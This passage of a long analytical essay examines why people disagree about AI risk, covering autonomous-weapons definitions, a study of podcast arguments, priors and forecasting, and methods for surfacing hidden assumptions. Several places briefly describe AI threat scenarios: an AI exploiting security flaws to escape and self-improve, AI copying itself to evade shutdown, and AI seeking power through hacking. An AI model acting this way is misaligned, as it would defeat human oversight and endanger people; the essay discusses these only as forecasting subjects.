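Each extra condition can only shrink the set of banned weapons. Giving the last machine an off-switch or removing its ability to learn would take it outside China's proposed ban. Few armies would want a machine that met every condition, and international humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, so the ban would cover almost nothing that states might otherwise use lawfully.

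China's proposal also leaves some weapons unclassified. Under it, highly autonomous weapons are acceptable if they comply with humanitarian law and people can suspend them at any time. The drone that nobody can recall doesn't meet that standard, but it also doesn't have all five features of an unacceptable weapon.

### Do the definitions cause the disagreement?

Gerald Mako thinks China's definition serves China's interests. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), he calls the line it draws "remarkably narrow" and argues that it leaves out many systems China is developing. China also says it will support a binding treaty only after countries agree on definitions and scope, so a long argument about definitions would delay one.

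This is suggestive, but we can't infer China's motives from the definition alone. A government that sincerely thought only uncontrollable weapons were wrong could write the same five conditions. China's stated reason is that broader bans could weaken countries' legitimate defences.

A better test is whether accepting a common definition brings the parties closer together, and it did not do so for Turkey and the Red Cross. At the expert group's closing session in 2026, the chair said that the working definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey was ready to accept the group's text, including this definition, but opposed using it as the basis for a binding treaty. The Red Cross also accepted the definition but wanted a treaty with stronger prohibitions than the draft contained.

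ThePrint reports that Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules because they think existing law is sufficient. They would object however the terms were defined. At the treaty's review conference in November 2026, countries agreed to spend two years working on an international instrument. Some had refused to "negotiate" one, so the countries settled on the word "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). They understood the difference and chose the vaguer word because they disagreed about whether to commit to a treaty.

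Definitions still account for some of the disagreement. According to a United Nations transcript, Israel welcomed the addition of "with lethal force" and said that other changes addressed its worries about a broad scope. A government that could accept rules for a few weapons might reject the same rules for many, so clear wording can remove some objections. But there is also a substantive dispute that would remain if we dropped the term "autonomous weapon". The Red Cross opposes letting an army use a drone that picks out and kills people without approval, even if its operator can recall it, whereas China might allow this if the drone complies with humanitarian law.

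### Task, stakes and reversibility

None of these studies asked people a broad question about autonomy and then a detailed one on the same scale, so nobody can calculate how much the added detail reduced disagreement. The best evidence comes from the intensive-care study. On each of five of the six tasks, at least 92% of the data scientists agreed on whether to use AI, but they split almost evenly on the sixth. Naming the task probably removes a good deal of disagreement about autonomy, at least among people who know the work well.

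The stakes help explain why people choose different levels of autonomy for different tasks. One data scientist supported automatic monitoring because patients wouldn't die if it sometimes failed, while another wanted a professional to approve prescriptions because mistakes are so harmful. But high stakes don't always divide people. A wrong prescription can be as dangerous as a wrong diagnosis, yet the panel overwhelmingly supported AI's help with prescriptions and split over diagnosis.

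People usually don't explain reversibility in enough detail. An off-switch prevents further harm only if someone notices the problem in time, and it can't undo what has already happened. The photo sorter has backups that can undo its mistakes, which a drone's recall button can't do. Someone who calls an agent safe because "we can always stop it" should say who is watching, how quickly they could act, and what damage the agent could do first. The Red Cross and China would still disagree about the drone given these details, because both already know that its operator can recall it and that doing so won't reverse any deaths it has caused.

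## Is what remains a difference of values or of how to weigh evidence?

The dispute over the drone is largely about what armies should be allowed to do, and disputes about whether AI will cause a catastrophe could also come from differences in values. Two people who assume the same scenario and use the same definitions may still want to protect different things. Or they may want the same things but weigh the evidence differently, perhaps because one trusts a kind of argument the other doesn't. Research can help if they disagree about evidence, but if their aims conflict, they usually need to bargain.

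### What podcast guests disagree about

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements by studying 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, from 2018 to April 2025. The podcast is a series of long interviews whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately rewrote each guest's views on AI as a chain of premises leading to a conclusion, and a third combined their answers. A premise could be a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a moral judgement.

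The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on a topic and looked for the root of each disagreement, meaning the earliest conflict that doesn't depend on another. For Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, the two extremes in Field's paper, the root was whether people can control AI. LeCun thinks designers can control how AI behaves, while Yampolskiy thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible. The models also attributed to Yampolskiy the unstated premise that the destruction of humanity is bad, which LeCun presumably accepts. But LeCun's premise about control was about AI in general and Yampolskiy's was about superintelligence, so even here they may have been picturing different systems.

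Truong and colleagues first reported that a moral premise was almost never the root of a disagreement. In September 2026 they revised the study, adding more arguments and a debate about AI companions, and allowing a disagreement to have several roots.

| Type of premise at the root | Extinction, first version | Extinction, revised | Jobs, revised | Companionship, revised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
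| Causal | 36.9% | 40.2% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 26.7% | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 18.8% | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Definitional | 17.3% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |
| Moral or evaluative | 1.2% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |

On these figures, people who argue about extinction mostly disagree about what causes what and what will happen. Truong and colleagues think the same split appears in most of the causal disputes. Some guests see AI as something people design and can therefore control, while others think its abilities emerge in ways that nobody can foresee. In the debate about jobs, the main causal question was whether the history of earlier technologies is a good guide.

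The low figures for values are more believable because the same method found many value disputes in the companionship debate. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded an AI companion company, said that 80% of its conversations make users feel better straight away. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman valued human company more, and didn't dispute any such measurement.

Still, the share of extinction disputes rooted in values rose ninefold between the two versions, so the result depends heavily on the method. The share rooted in definitions fell from 17.3% to 4.0%, so the study is a poor guide to how many of these disputes are verbal.

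Looking for the earliest conflict also makes moral ones harder to find. People usually say what will happen before they say whether it would be bad, so moral conflicts tend to come late in the chain. In the revised study, evaluative premises accounted for 16.1% of all conflicts about extinction but only 11.1% of the roots. They made up 16.6% of the premises in those arguments, so guests clashed over values about as often as they would if conflicts fell on premises at random. Conflicts over values were less common than conflicts over causes and forecasts, but they were not negligible.

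In the first version, guests had also left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated. The models filled these in with what a coherent speaker would need to believe. If a guest cared unusually little about human extinction and didn't say so, a model would probably have supplied the ordinary view. In earlier work that Truong and colleagues cite, language models tended to attribute conflicts to causal beliefs too often, an error in the same direction as the headline result.

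The strongest checks were on the models' extraction of the arguments. Two people reviewed 200 chains, found no invented content and accepted 196 without reservation. The reported checks on later steps compare the models with each other, which is weaker evidence because models can agree due to a shared bias. In the extinction debate, the first two models both found the conflict in 74% of cases and agreed on its type in 85% of those.

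### Do the guests represent the field?

One host chose all the guests. About 88% of those who discussed AI risk were men, and academics and technology executives made up more than 60%. Very few worked in public policy. A guest who can talk for three hours probably has a more developed and distinctive view than most researchers who answer surveys.

The number of comparisons makes the sample look bigger than it is. The first version had 1,072 disagreements about extinction, but they came from only 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic arguments, each of which appeared in dozens of pairs. One guest with an unusual argument could therefore affect many results. (The revision included a statistical test that allows for this.)

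The guests were not answering each other, and some spoke years apart. The revised study compares the views on jobs of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the investor Ray Dalio, who had appeared more than 300 episodes earlier. Dalio worried that automation widens gaps in wealth, while Altman expected AI to make society much richer. They may disagree about economics, or Dalio may have been thinking of much weaker AI. The models would label either case a causal disagreement, so some of the study's apparently substantive disagreements could still come from unstated context.

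The podcast study is decent evidence that well-known people who argue about extinction rarely start from openly different moral views, but it can't show how often AI researchers in general do.

### Which harms deserve attention?

Truong and colleagues compared only people discussing the same risk, and excluded pairs whose arguments concerned different aspects of it. They would therefore not have counted a disagreement between two guests about whether to worry about extinction or surveillance.

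Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) think this choice of subject matters a lot. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk to find what the writers took for granted. Many papers measured AI against human abilities, then moved from AI to "artificial general intelligence" without defining it well. Some assumed that future systems would be conscious. Almost none discussed the chips, money, politics or corporate ownership that AI depends on.

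The last of these omissions is unstated context of the kind that separated Ruth and Joel. A paper that leaves out regulators and chip supplies still depends on assumptions about both, and a reader may assume something different. But Bareis and colleagues mostly use words such as "many" to describe how common each assumption is, and don't count the papers that rely on it. They acknowledge that critical scholars seem to publish in places their database search didn't cover. They also looked mainly for the hidden assumptions of people who warn about AI, and sceptics have some too, such as that institutions will adapt in time.

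Their search ended in September 2024, and some of what they call speculative has since become ordinary. They object that writers portray AI as an autonomous agent. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who is very worried about AI, points out that people used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without a human in the loop. Cotra (2026) observes in *Science and speculation* that people have now done all three. This answers only part of the objection, because agents still need chips and electricity, and somebody owns them.

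Bareis and colleagues also argue that public attention is limited, so attention to one possible future takes attention away from another future or a present problem. Their examples of neglected problems include the power of large technology companies and AI-assisted policing of vulnerable groups. On this view, someone who chooses to study extinction has already chosen what matters, whether or not they say so.

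That can be true, but people with the same aims would also choose different subjects if they held different beliefs. Suppose Ruth and Joel both want to save as many of the roughly 8 billion people alive today as they can. If Ruth puts the risk of extinction at 1%, her expected death toll is 80 million. If Joel puts it at 0.0000001%, the lowest forecast at the start of the adversarial collaboration, his is eight. Joel should work on something else, even though he and Ruth have the same aim.

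Values matter more when the probability is tiny. Defenders of longtermism usually claim that a future life counts as much as a present one and that there could be an enormous number of future lives. Bareis and colleagues, who criticise longtermism, describe it instead as the view that all possible future lives are more valuable than those of people alive now. If Joel counted a million future people for everyone alive today, his eight expected deaths would become eight million lost lives, and he might change his mind about what to study. Ruth's forecast gave her a good reason to study extinction without counting any future people.

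Much of the critics' case is about whether these futures are plausible. Bareis and colleagues doubt that they are and call them "wishful worries", a borrowed phrase for problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones. One way to test whether aims differ too is to ask a critic who studies surveillance what they would work on if they were convinced that extinction had a 10% chance, and to ask a safety researcher the same question supposing the chance were practically zero. If both would switch, they disagree about the facts. A critic who would stay with surveillance, perhaps because they put justice for vulnerable groups ahead of the number of deaths, has a different objective.

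### Slow history or a more intelligent species

Rosenberg and colleagues found that arguments in the adversarial collaboration often led back to broader views of how the world works. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to other animals when a more intelligent species arrived. Humans drove large mammals to extinction on most continents, and by that comparison humanity is in danger as soon as AI becomes much more capable than people.

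Two reasonable choices of past cases can lead to very different estimates. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a probability from past cases. If something happened s times in n cases, the estimate for the next case is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose Joel counts 100 major technologies, none of which ended humanity. His estimate is 1/102, or about 1%. Suppose Ruth counts five continents that humans reached, four of which lost their large mammals. Her estimate is 5/7, or about 71%. Ruth and Joel use the same formula and could agree about every case on both lists, but they disagree about which list AI belongs on.

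Neither list fits very well. Joel's could not have included a technology that ended humanity, because nobody would be left to make the list. Ruth's leaves out that people design AI and decide when to switch it on, while mammoths had no such control over humans. The choice between the lists closely resembles the split that Truong and colleagues found on the podcast. LeCun compared AI to jet engines, which engineers made safe over decades. Someone who expects AI's abilities to emerge unpredictably has less reason to find that comparison reassuring.

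The two groups also differed in how much they trusted theory. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help much in forecasting. This difference alone could produce a gap as large as the real one. Suppose Ruth and Joel both accept that a certain argument, if sound, implies a 30% chance of catastrophe, and that the chance is otherwise 0.1%. If Ruth gives the argument an 80% chance of being sound, her estimate is

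0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 0.1% = 24%

If Joel has seen many clever arguments fail and gives this one a 1% chance of being right, his estimate is 0.4%. He might find no faulty step and still think that arguments of this type are usually wrong.

The cruxes show what kind of evidence each group wanted. The concerned group's highest-ranked cruxes tended to be about alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. One question was about a language model that was unable to describe violence, and a "yes" required "robust theoretical reasoning". That answer would have cut the concerned group's median estimate from 25% to 8%. Several of them, who had little interest in violent text, explained that they cared about the theory because it would mean that researchers had learned a great deal about how these models work.

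If the groups have different worldviews, their forecasts should also differ on subjects other than AI. There is a little evidence that they do. The concerned group thought a long war between major powers by 2030 was much more likely than the sceptics did. But some participants may have expected AI to make such a war more likely, and the evidence comes from a single question put to 22 people. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much of anyone's view comes from explicit argument, how much from a worldview that is hard to put into words, and how much from motives unrelated to evidence.

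### Should governments wait for better evidence?

Some sceptics reject the case for worry before considering probabilities. Truong and colleagues compared the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction. Yudkowsky described an AI that finds security flaws in the computers it is being trained on, escapes to others and improves itself there until it is smart enough to kill everyone. Andreessen considered such arguments untestable and self-contradictory.

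The models classed these conflicts as factual and causal, but Truong and colleagues observe that the two men partly disagree about what kind of claim counts as evidence. None of the five types fits that disagreement. When a model invented a label such as "epistemic" for a conflict, the researchers reclassified it by hand. They classed one such conflict, about whether it is valid to assign probabilities to these risks, as evaluative. They had to reclassify only a handful of conflicts about extinction, but the models may have classed others like Andreessen's as factual or causal. So the table of roots doesn't cleanly separate values from standards of evidence.

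Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, argued in a 2024 essay that existential-risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. A person can accept this without thinking the risk is small. The forecasts in the adversarial collaboration were so far apart that a government basing a law on one of them would mostly be choosing whom to believe. Bareis and colleagues add that a number makes a guess sound objective and gives its author the standing of an expert. They also think that claiming a measure would reduce the risk by a given percentage puts pressure on people to take it.

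Cotra strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger but has some sympathy for their standard. She compares science to a court, which refuses to hear rumours about a defendant even though rumours are sometimes informative. Strict rules of evidence make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 the warming that human emissions of carbon dioxide would cause, and she reckons that a scientific consensus took about another 80 years. But the rules also let people with very different starting views agree on a set of facts. She fears that if governments relaxed them, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI well.

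With AI, however, she thinks these cautious norms "have a serious chance of getting us killed", because the technology changes faster than scientists can study it. Her example is a randomised trial by METR, which found that early-2025 AI tools seemed to slow experienced programmers down. When METR tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on, because they didn't want to be assigned their usual tasks without AI. She still sees a chance, though she doesn't say how large, of reaching a consensus in time, because there is so much for researchers to test and AI itself may speed up the work.

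Arrhenius is a slightly unfair example, since we remember him because he was right. A government that had acted on every speculative warning since 1896 would have acted on many bad ones. But the example shows that a speculative claim can be correct, and that waiting for consensus has a downside.

Whether a probability is too unreliable to use also depends on the policy. Suppose a safety test is worth its cost if the risk of catastrophe is above 0.05%, and a ten-year halt to AI development is worth it only above 5%. The sceptics' final median of 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% both justify the test, so the government can require it without knowing which is right. Only the concerned group's figure justifies the halt. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is therefore a much stronger argument against expensive policies than against cheap ones.

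How much evidence people require before acting depends on their values. Criminal courts demand proof beyond reasonable doubt because most people think it is worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. Similarly, someone who thinks delaying new medicines would be terrible may want strong evidence before slowing AI down, while someone who gives great weight to the survival of humanity may accept weaker evidence. These two people could argue about whether the evidence is "good enough" while agreeing completely about how strong it is.

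### Would a good forecasting record settle it?

If worried people had predicted AI progress better than unworried people, that would be some reason to trust how they weigh evidence. One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament was when AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025, about five years earlier than the experts had expected and ten years earlier than the less worried superforecasters had.

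This counts slightly in the experts' favour. It is only one question, and people who always expect rapid progress will score well whenever progress is rapid. The question is also about what AI can do, so a forecaster could have correctly predicted the month of the medal while believing that people will keep AI under control. Where the two groups made the same near-term forecasts, their scores will also be the same, even if they disagree widely about extinction.

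A better test needs a question closer to the danger itself and on which the groups disagree. The METR question about AI that can copy itself and evade shutdown is probably the best candidate. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so lower scores are better.

| Outcome by the end of 2030 | Sceptics' score (forecast 1%) | Concerned group's score (forecast 25%) |
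| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| No | 0.0001 | 0.06 |

A "yes" would count heavily against the sceptics, while a "no" would count only slightly against the concerned group, who also thought "no" was more likely. Either result would be weak evidence about what happens between 2030 and 2100.

### Is a prior an unstated assumption?

A prior is the probability that a person gives to something before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. Bayes' rule describes how the evidence should change it:

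odds afterwards = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Cotra doubts that people will ever agree on subtle questions about priors. She thinks science avoids this problem by building up evidence with likelihood ratios so large that the priors stop mattering. Here, the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

Here is how that would work for a sceptic who starts at 0.1% and a concerned person who starts at 25%, if they agree on how strong the evidence is.

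| Likelihood ratio | Sceptic | Concerned | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 (reassuring) | 0.01% | 3.2% | 3.2 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 76.9% | 75.9 |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 99.7% | 49.7 |
| 100,000 | 99.0% | 99.997% | 1.0 |

Suppose two people start with low but different estimates of AI risk and respond to evidence in the same way. Reassuring evidence quickly brings their estimates together. Alarming evidence drives the estimates apart at first, and they don't come close to agreeing until it is overwhelming. One person can therefore seem to be ignoring evidence that both are weighing in the same way.

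The real groups differed in more than their priors. The median sceptic expected to go from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes" on the METR question, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. If the concerned group had thought the evidence equally strong, their median would have risen from 25% to about 77%, but it didn't change. Medians can hide what individuals think, but the groups evidently didn't agree about what a "yes" would mean.

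A prior is arguably an unstated assumption, since people seldom mention it and it can help a lot when they do. Once a sceptic explains that they start from the slow pace of history, the other side can stop repeating arguments about AI and ask why history is the right comparison. A prior can also rest on more ordinary unstated assumptions. Joel's may be low only because he pictures a tool like earlier tools. If so, asking him to suppose an AI with its own goals should raise his estimate.

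If Joel's estimate stays low even then, his prior is part of his answer, unlike the system, the date and the outcome, which determine the question he is answering. Ruth can know exactly what his prior is and still think he is wrong. David Thorstad, whose paper was among those that Bareis and colleagues reviewed, writes that the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence is extraordinary and needs "correspondingly extraordinary evidence". Someone who thinks a more capable species usually displaces a less capable one won't find AI displacing people so extraordinary, and that person and Thorstad disagree about the world.

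The claim that unstated context explains disagreement about AI is worth testing only if priors don't count as unstated context. Two consistent people who have the same evidence and agree about how strong it is can differ only in their priors, so if priors counted, any dispute that remained would confirm the claim. If priors are excluded, the difference between the sceptics' view of history and the concerned group's is substantive, although each side may need to have it pointed out.

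The distinction also affects what people can do about a disagreement. A survey designer can supply a missing date in a few words, but rewording the question won't change Joel's view of history. He and Ruth can still agree in advance how strongly various findings would count, even if they start from different probabilities. In the table, three independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 10 each would bring the sceptic to even odds, while the concerned person would be at 77% after the first. A government that waited for both to think catastrophe more likely than not would have to wait for the other two findings, and Cotra worries that there may not be time.

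## Which methods bring hidden assumptions to light?

Asking people to list their assumptions will miss the ones they haven't noticed. One participant in the adversarial collaboration realised only during the project that their forecast had left out regulation. Researchers have several ways of finding such gaps, from trial interviews to language models that reconstruct the missing premises of an argument. A reliable method should pass three tests:

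- It reveals assumptions that people did not volunteer.
- Different teams who use it on the same people or texts find the same assumptions.
- Answers change once the researchers state the assumption to everyone, and change more than the answers of a group who simply reconsider.

A method can uncover something a speaker left unstated without showing that the speaker assumed it or that it affects their view. An analyst who writes down what a speaker "must have" assumed will always find something unstated, but may have made it up. If a second team finds the same assumption, invention is less likely, though both teams could share a prejudice. A real assumption may also have no effect on the speaker's conclusion. For example, Joel may picture a chatbot when he hears "AI" and still give the same forecast when Ruth tells him to picture something stronger.

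Nobody seems to have directly compared these methods on any of the three tests. Existing comparisons measure other things. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) compares how two established protocols combine experts' answers, but it had only three experts, all neurologists. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports that one protocol's accuracy has compared well with that of prediction markets in early studies.

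Comparing the methods directly wouldn't be very hard. Researchers could tell half of a group that governments will regulate AI strictly and the other half that they won't, without mentioning that the briefings differ, and then see which method uncovers the difference. Because the researchers planted the assumption, they would know whether a method had found it. Until someone does this, readers have to judge the methods on separate, uneven evidence.

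| Method | What people do | What it exposes best | How it tends to fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resolution criteria and trial interviews | Explain how they read a draft question, which its writers then tighten | Different meanings, dates and thresholds | People fill in whatever the rules leave out |
| IDEA protocol | Estimate alone, discuss the spread of answers, estimate again | Misreadings that make someone's answer stand out | Nobody notices an assumption the whole group shares |
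| Conditional forecasts | Give a probability supposing that an event happens | Events that people silently expect or rule out | People imagine different versions of the event |
| Conditional trees | Name events that would change their forecast | The dates and warning signs behind a forecast | The work is slow, and few people agree on which events matter |
| Opponent summaries and double crux | Restate the other side's case, then look for a belief that both forecasts depend on | Reasons one side finds too obvious to mention | No such belief exists |
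| Causal models | Split the path to harm into steps and estimate each one | Missing steps, and links between steps | The model omits a path |
| Language models | Let a model extract premises or summarise a panel | Premises that an argument needs | The model adds a premise the speaker doesn't hold |

### Trying out the question

Strict resolution criteria make a question's writer choose a date, a threshold and a way of settling disputes. They don't show how respondents will read the question, so survey designers also hold trial interviews. The interviewer asks a few people similar to the intended respondents to think aloud while answering a draft question and to restate it in their own words. The interviewer can then ask about particular gaps, such as "Which AI systems did you have in mind?" If two people read the draft differently, the writer revises it and tests it again.

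Without this step, experts can misread the question, as happened in a pilot study of AI-assisted hacking. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with an AI model's help, if a given hacking exercise was the hardest one the model could solve. Nine experts attended and seven stayed to the end. For each exercise, they had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. In conversations after the workshop, the researchers confirmed that two experts had misread the question, and they threw out those experts' answers.

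Neither the written instructions nor the discussion had cleared up the misreading, so talking to people individually seems to reveal things they don't volunteer. If the researchers had held the same conversations beforehand, they could have fixed the question and not lost the answers. Nobody asked the two experts again, so the study doesn't show how far their estimates would have moved.

Question writers can find some hidden assumptions without consulting respondents. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) had its question writers draft several versions of each question, then invent cases in which the answer would be "yes" although the worrying outcome hadn't happened, or "no" although it had. This method is good for finding loopholes but less good for finding out what respondents will assume, because the writers can only invent readings that occur to them. The agencies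 that checked the Great Barrier Reef questions for clarity knew the subject thoroughly and still missed two ambiguous ones.

Longer criteria also take more effort to read. McCaslin and colleagues counted mental effort as a reason to prefer one version of a question over another. They were right to, because a respondent who skips a clause answers a different question from one who reads it.

### The IDEA protocol

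The reef study followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts first make private estimates, then a facilitator leads a discussion of what the question means and what evidence there is, and then the experts privately estimate again. Each estimate includes the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies within the range. The researchers combine the second estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus.

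The protocol is best at exposing a misreading that leads to an unusual estimate, like the participant's 60 starfish. Hemming and colleagues found little sign that people were just following the group. Participants changed their best guess on a median of only three of the 13 questions, and the typical participant who made changes improved about two-thirds of the guesses they changed.

*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) found the same result on a very different subject. In the study, 25 people, mostly young psychology researchers, judged whether 25 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the research. Of the 625 judgements, 254 became more accurate after discussion, 121 became less accurate and 250 stayed the same. The improvements averaged 13 percentage points and the deteriorations 11. Everyone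 took part in a discussion, though, so this study has the same weakness as the one on the reef. People may also have improved because they heard new evidence, rather than because the discussion revealed unstated context.

Experts' answers also tend to converge after discussion. *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, which used IDEA to estimate how African wildlife fares under different land uses, reports a smaller standard error after discussion for 85% of the scores for vertebrates and 88% of those for plants. The experts were supposed to agree on what the questions meant while remaining free to disagree about the species. But, as with any Delphi panel, a narrower spread doesn't show whether they came to read the questions the same way or changed their views about the species.

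Wintle and colleagues come closest to testing whether different people find the same things in what experts say. Three analysts independently sorted participants' written reasons into 24 categories, and the study used only the categories on which the analysts agreed well enough, which is more than most studies do. But the analysts shared a codebook and had met twice to resolve their differences. They were also sorting reasons that people had written down, and it is probably much harder to agree about what somebody left out.

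IDEA doesn't reveal assumptions that the whole group shares, and more rounds won't fix this. The facilitator looks for problems where answers differ, so if all ten members take it for granted that governments will do nothing about AI, no answer stands out and nobody raises the matter. The best protection is to recruit people who are likely to assume different things. The protocol is also a lot of work for the experts. In the ransomware study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, one model of one type of attack had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates.

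### Conditional forecasts

A researcher who suspects that a particular assumption is shaping people's forecasts can ask them how likely it is to hold and what they would forecast if it did. In the studies of economists and of AI sceptics, this revealed both agreement and disagreement that people's overall forecasts had hidden.

Simple arithmetic can expose an assumption the forecaster hasn't noticed. Suppose Joel puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%, the chance of rapid AI progress at 20%, and the risk if progress is rapid at 10%. Rapid progress alone contributes 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, which is twice his total. Joel may have made a mistake, or he may have been picturing slow progress when he gave the 1%. McCaslin and colleagues built this check into their survey, which prompted people to revise their numbers when they were inconsistent. The prompt doesn't distinguish mistakes from hidden assumptions,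 so it would be worth asking Joel which it was.

People can also take the word "if" in two ways, as news that something has happened or as a change they imagine making to the world. McCaslin and colleagues asked whether, by 2050, developers would have to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, because it had sought power by means such as hacking or seizing weapons. Learning that this had happened would be alarming, but imagining a world in which developers catch such systems and shut them down might be reassuring. On average, a "yes" raised forecasts of extinction by a factor of 1.4 among concerned experts and 2.4 among sceptical superforecasters. But two people who differ over such a question may agree about AI and disagree about which way to take the "if".

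The Effective Altruism Forum post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing someone else's breakdown of the problem and filling in your own probabilities. If Joel uses Ruth's scenarios, he may find one he had never considered. He may also find that he can't assign probabilities because her scenarios leave out the future he expects, which would be just as useful to know.

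### Conditional trees

Conditional forecasts only test the events a researcher thinks to ask about. FRI developed conditional trees to get the events from experts instead, and McCaslin and colleagues tried the method between May 2022 and October 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. They then named an event, at least 10% likely, that would greatly change that estimate, and gave the new estimate. Next they assumed this event had happened and looked for a later one, and so on, usually for three dates. The result is a tree whose branches are "yes" and "no" answers to whether each event happens, and whose tips are revised probabilities of extinction. FRI's staff turned the events into 75 questions with resolution criteria.

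Eight superforecasters then gave each question about a minute's thought. McCaslin and colleagues kept 13 for a longer survey, choosing mostly high-scoring questions but also a few for other reasons, including two at random from the bottom half. Finally, they compared questions from the trees with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, scoring each by the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that its answer should remove, on average.

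| Question | Source | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Trees | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, banking, travel or the internet | Trees | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Trees | 1.68% |
| Success of "superalignment", the control of AI far more capable than people | Websites | 0.28% |
| AI passes a version of the Turing test | Websites | 0.27% |

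Among questions about events by 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the websites, because their users choose questions they find interesting or important and aren't trying to learn about extinction. The eight judges were also not typical forecasters, since they had all just spent weeks on the adversarial collaboration.

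The interviews revealed at least one assumption by accident. McCaslin and colleagues had planned to ask everyone about 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these years made little sense to people who expected AI to advance quickly, so the interviewers began letting participants choose their own. A questionnaire with fixed years would have hidden this difference.

The study provides less evidence on the other two tests. Each person had one interviewer, so it can't show whether a different interviewer would have drawn out the same tree, although many of the 75 questions overlapped, which is mildly encouraging. The judges also disagreed widely about which questions mattered. For every question in the main survey, at least one respondent would have learned little or nothing from the answer. The scores also depend on how people expect to change their minds, and nobody will know whether they do so as predicted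 until the first questions resolve in 2030.

The answer to a good question can also leave people further apart. Both groups' top-ranked question for 2030 was about AI systems shutting people out of voting and banking. By the published averages, a "yes" would raise the concerned experts' forecast from about 17% to 32% and the superforecasters' from 0.25% to about 3.4%. The ratio between the forecasts would fall from 67 to about nine, but the gap would grow from about 17 to about 29 percentage points. The tree shows that both groups take this event seriously, but not whether they picture it the same way.

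### Stating the other side's case

Another approach is to have opponents question each other. In the simplest version, Joel summarises Ruth's view and she corrects him until she accepts the summary. She will probably correct him most on things she thought too obvious to mention. For example, she might say, "No, I'm supposing that nobody regulates it", which states her assumption about how people will respond.

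The Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation in California, popularised a technique called double crux that goes a step further. Each person names beliefs that, if wrong, would change their conclusion. The two then look for a belief on both lists that they disagree about. Suppose Ruth would become much less worried if she learned that people could always shut AI agents down, and Joel would become much more worried if he learned that they couldn't. They can then investigate shutdown instead of arguing about catastrophe. They should also check that they have the same kind of agent in mind, since Ruth may be thinking of agents that hide and Joel of agents that sit on one company's computers.

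People who know an opponent's arguments well may still not know which questions would change that opponent's mind. McCaslin et al. asked five colleagues and collaborators who knew the concerned experts well to rank the 75 questions as those experts would. Their predictions only weakly matched the experts' own ratings. A question about AI systems making purchases by themselves was one of two picked at random from the bottom half of the predicted ranking, yet it came second among the experts' questions for 2030. Only four to six experts rated each question, so one high rating could have raised its rank. Still, asking people what would change their minds is safer than predicting it.

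Scientists who have worked with their opponents report finding hidden differences. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. One said the teams first discovered that they had been measuring their variables differently. Another said that having to justify every choice made them aware of choices the other team found arbitrary. A third learned when their own intuition held and when their collaborator's did, which is very similar to what happened to Kahneman and Klein.

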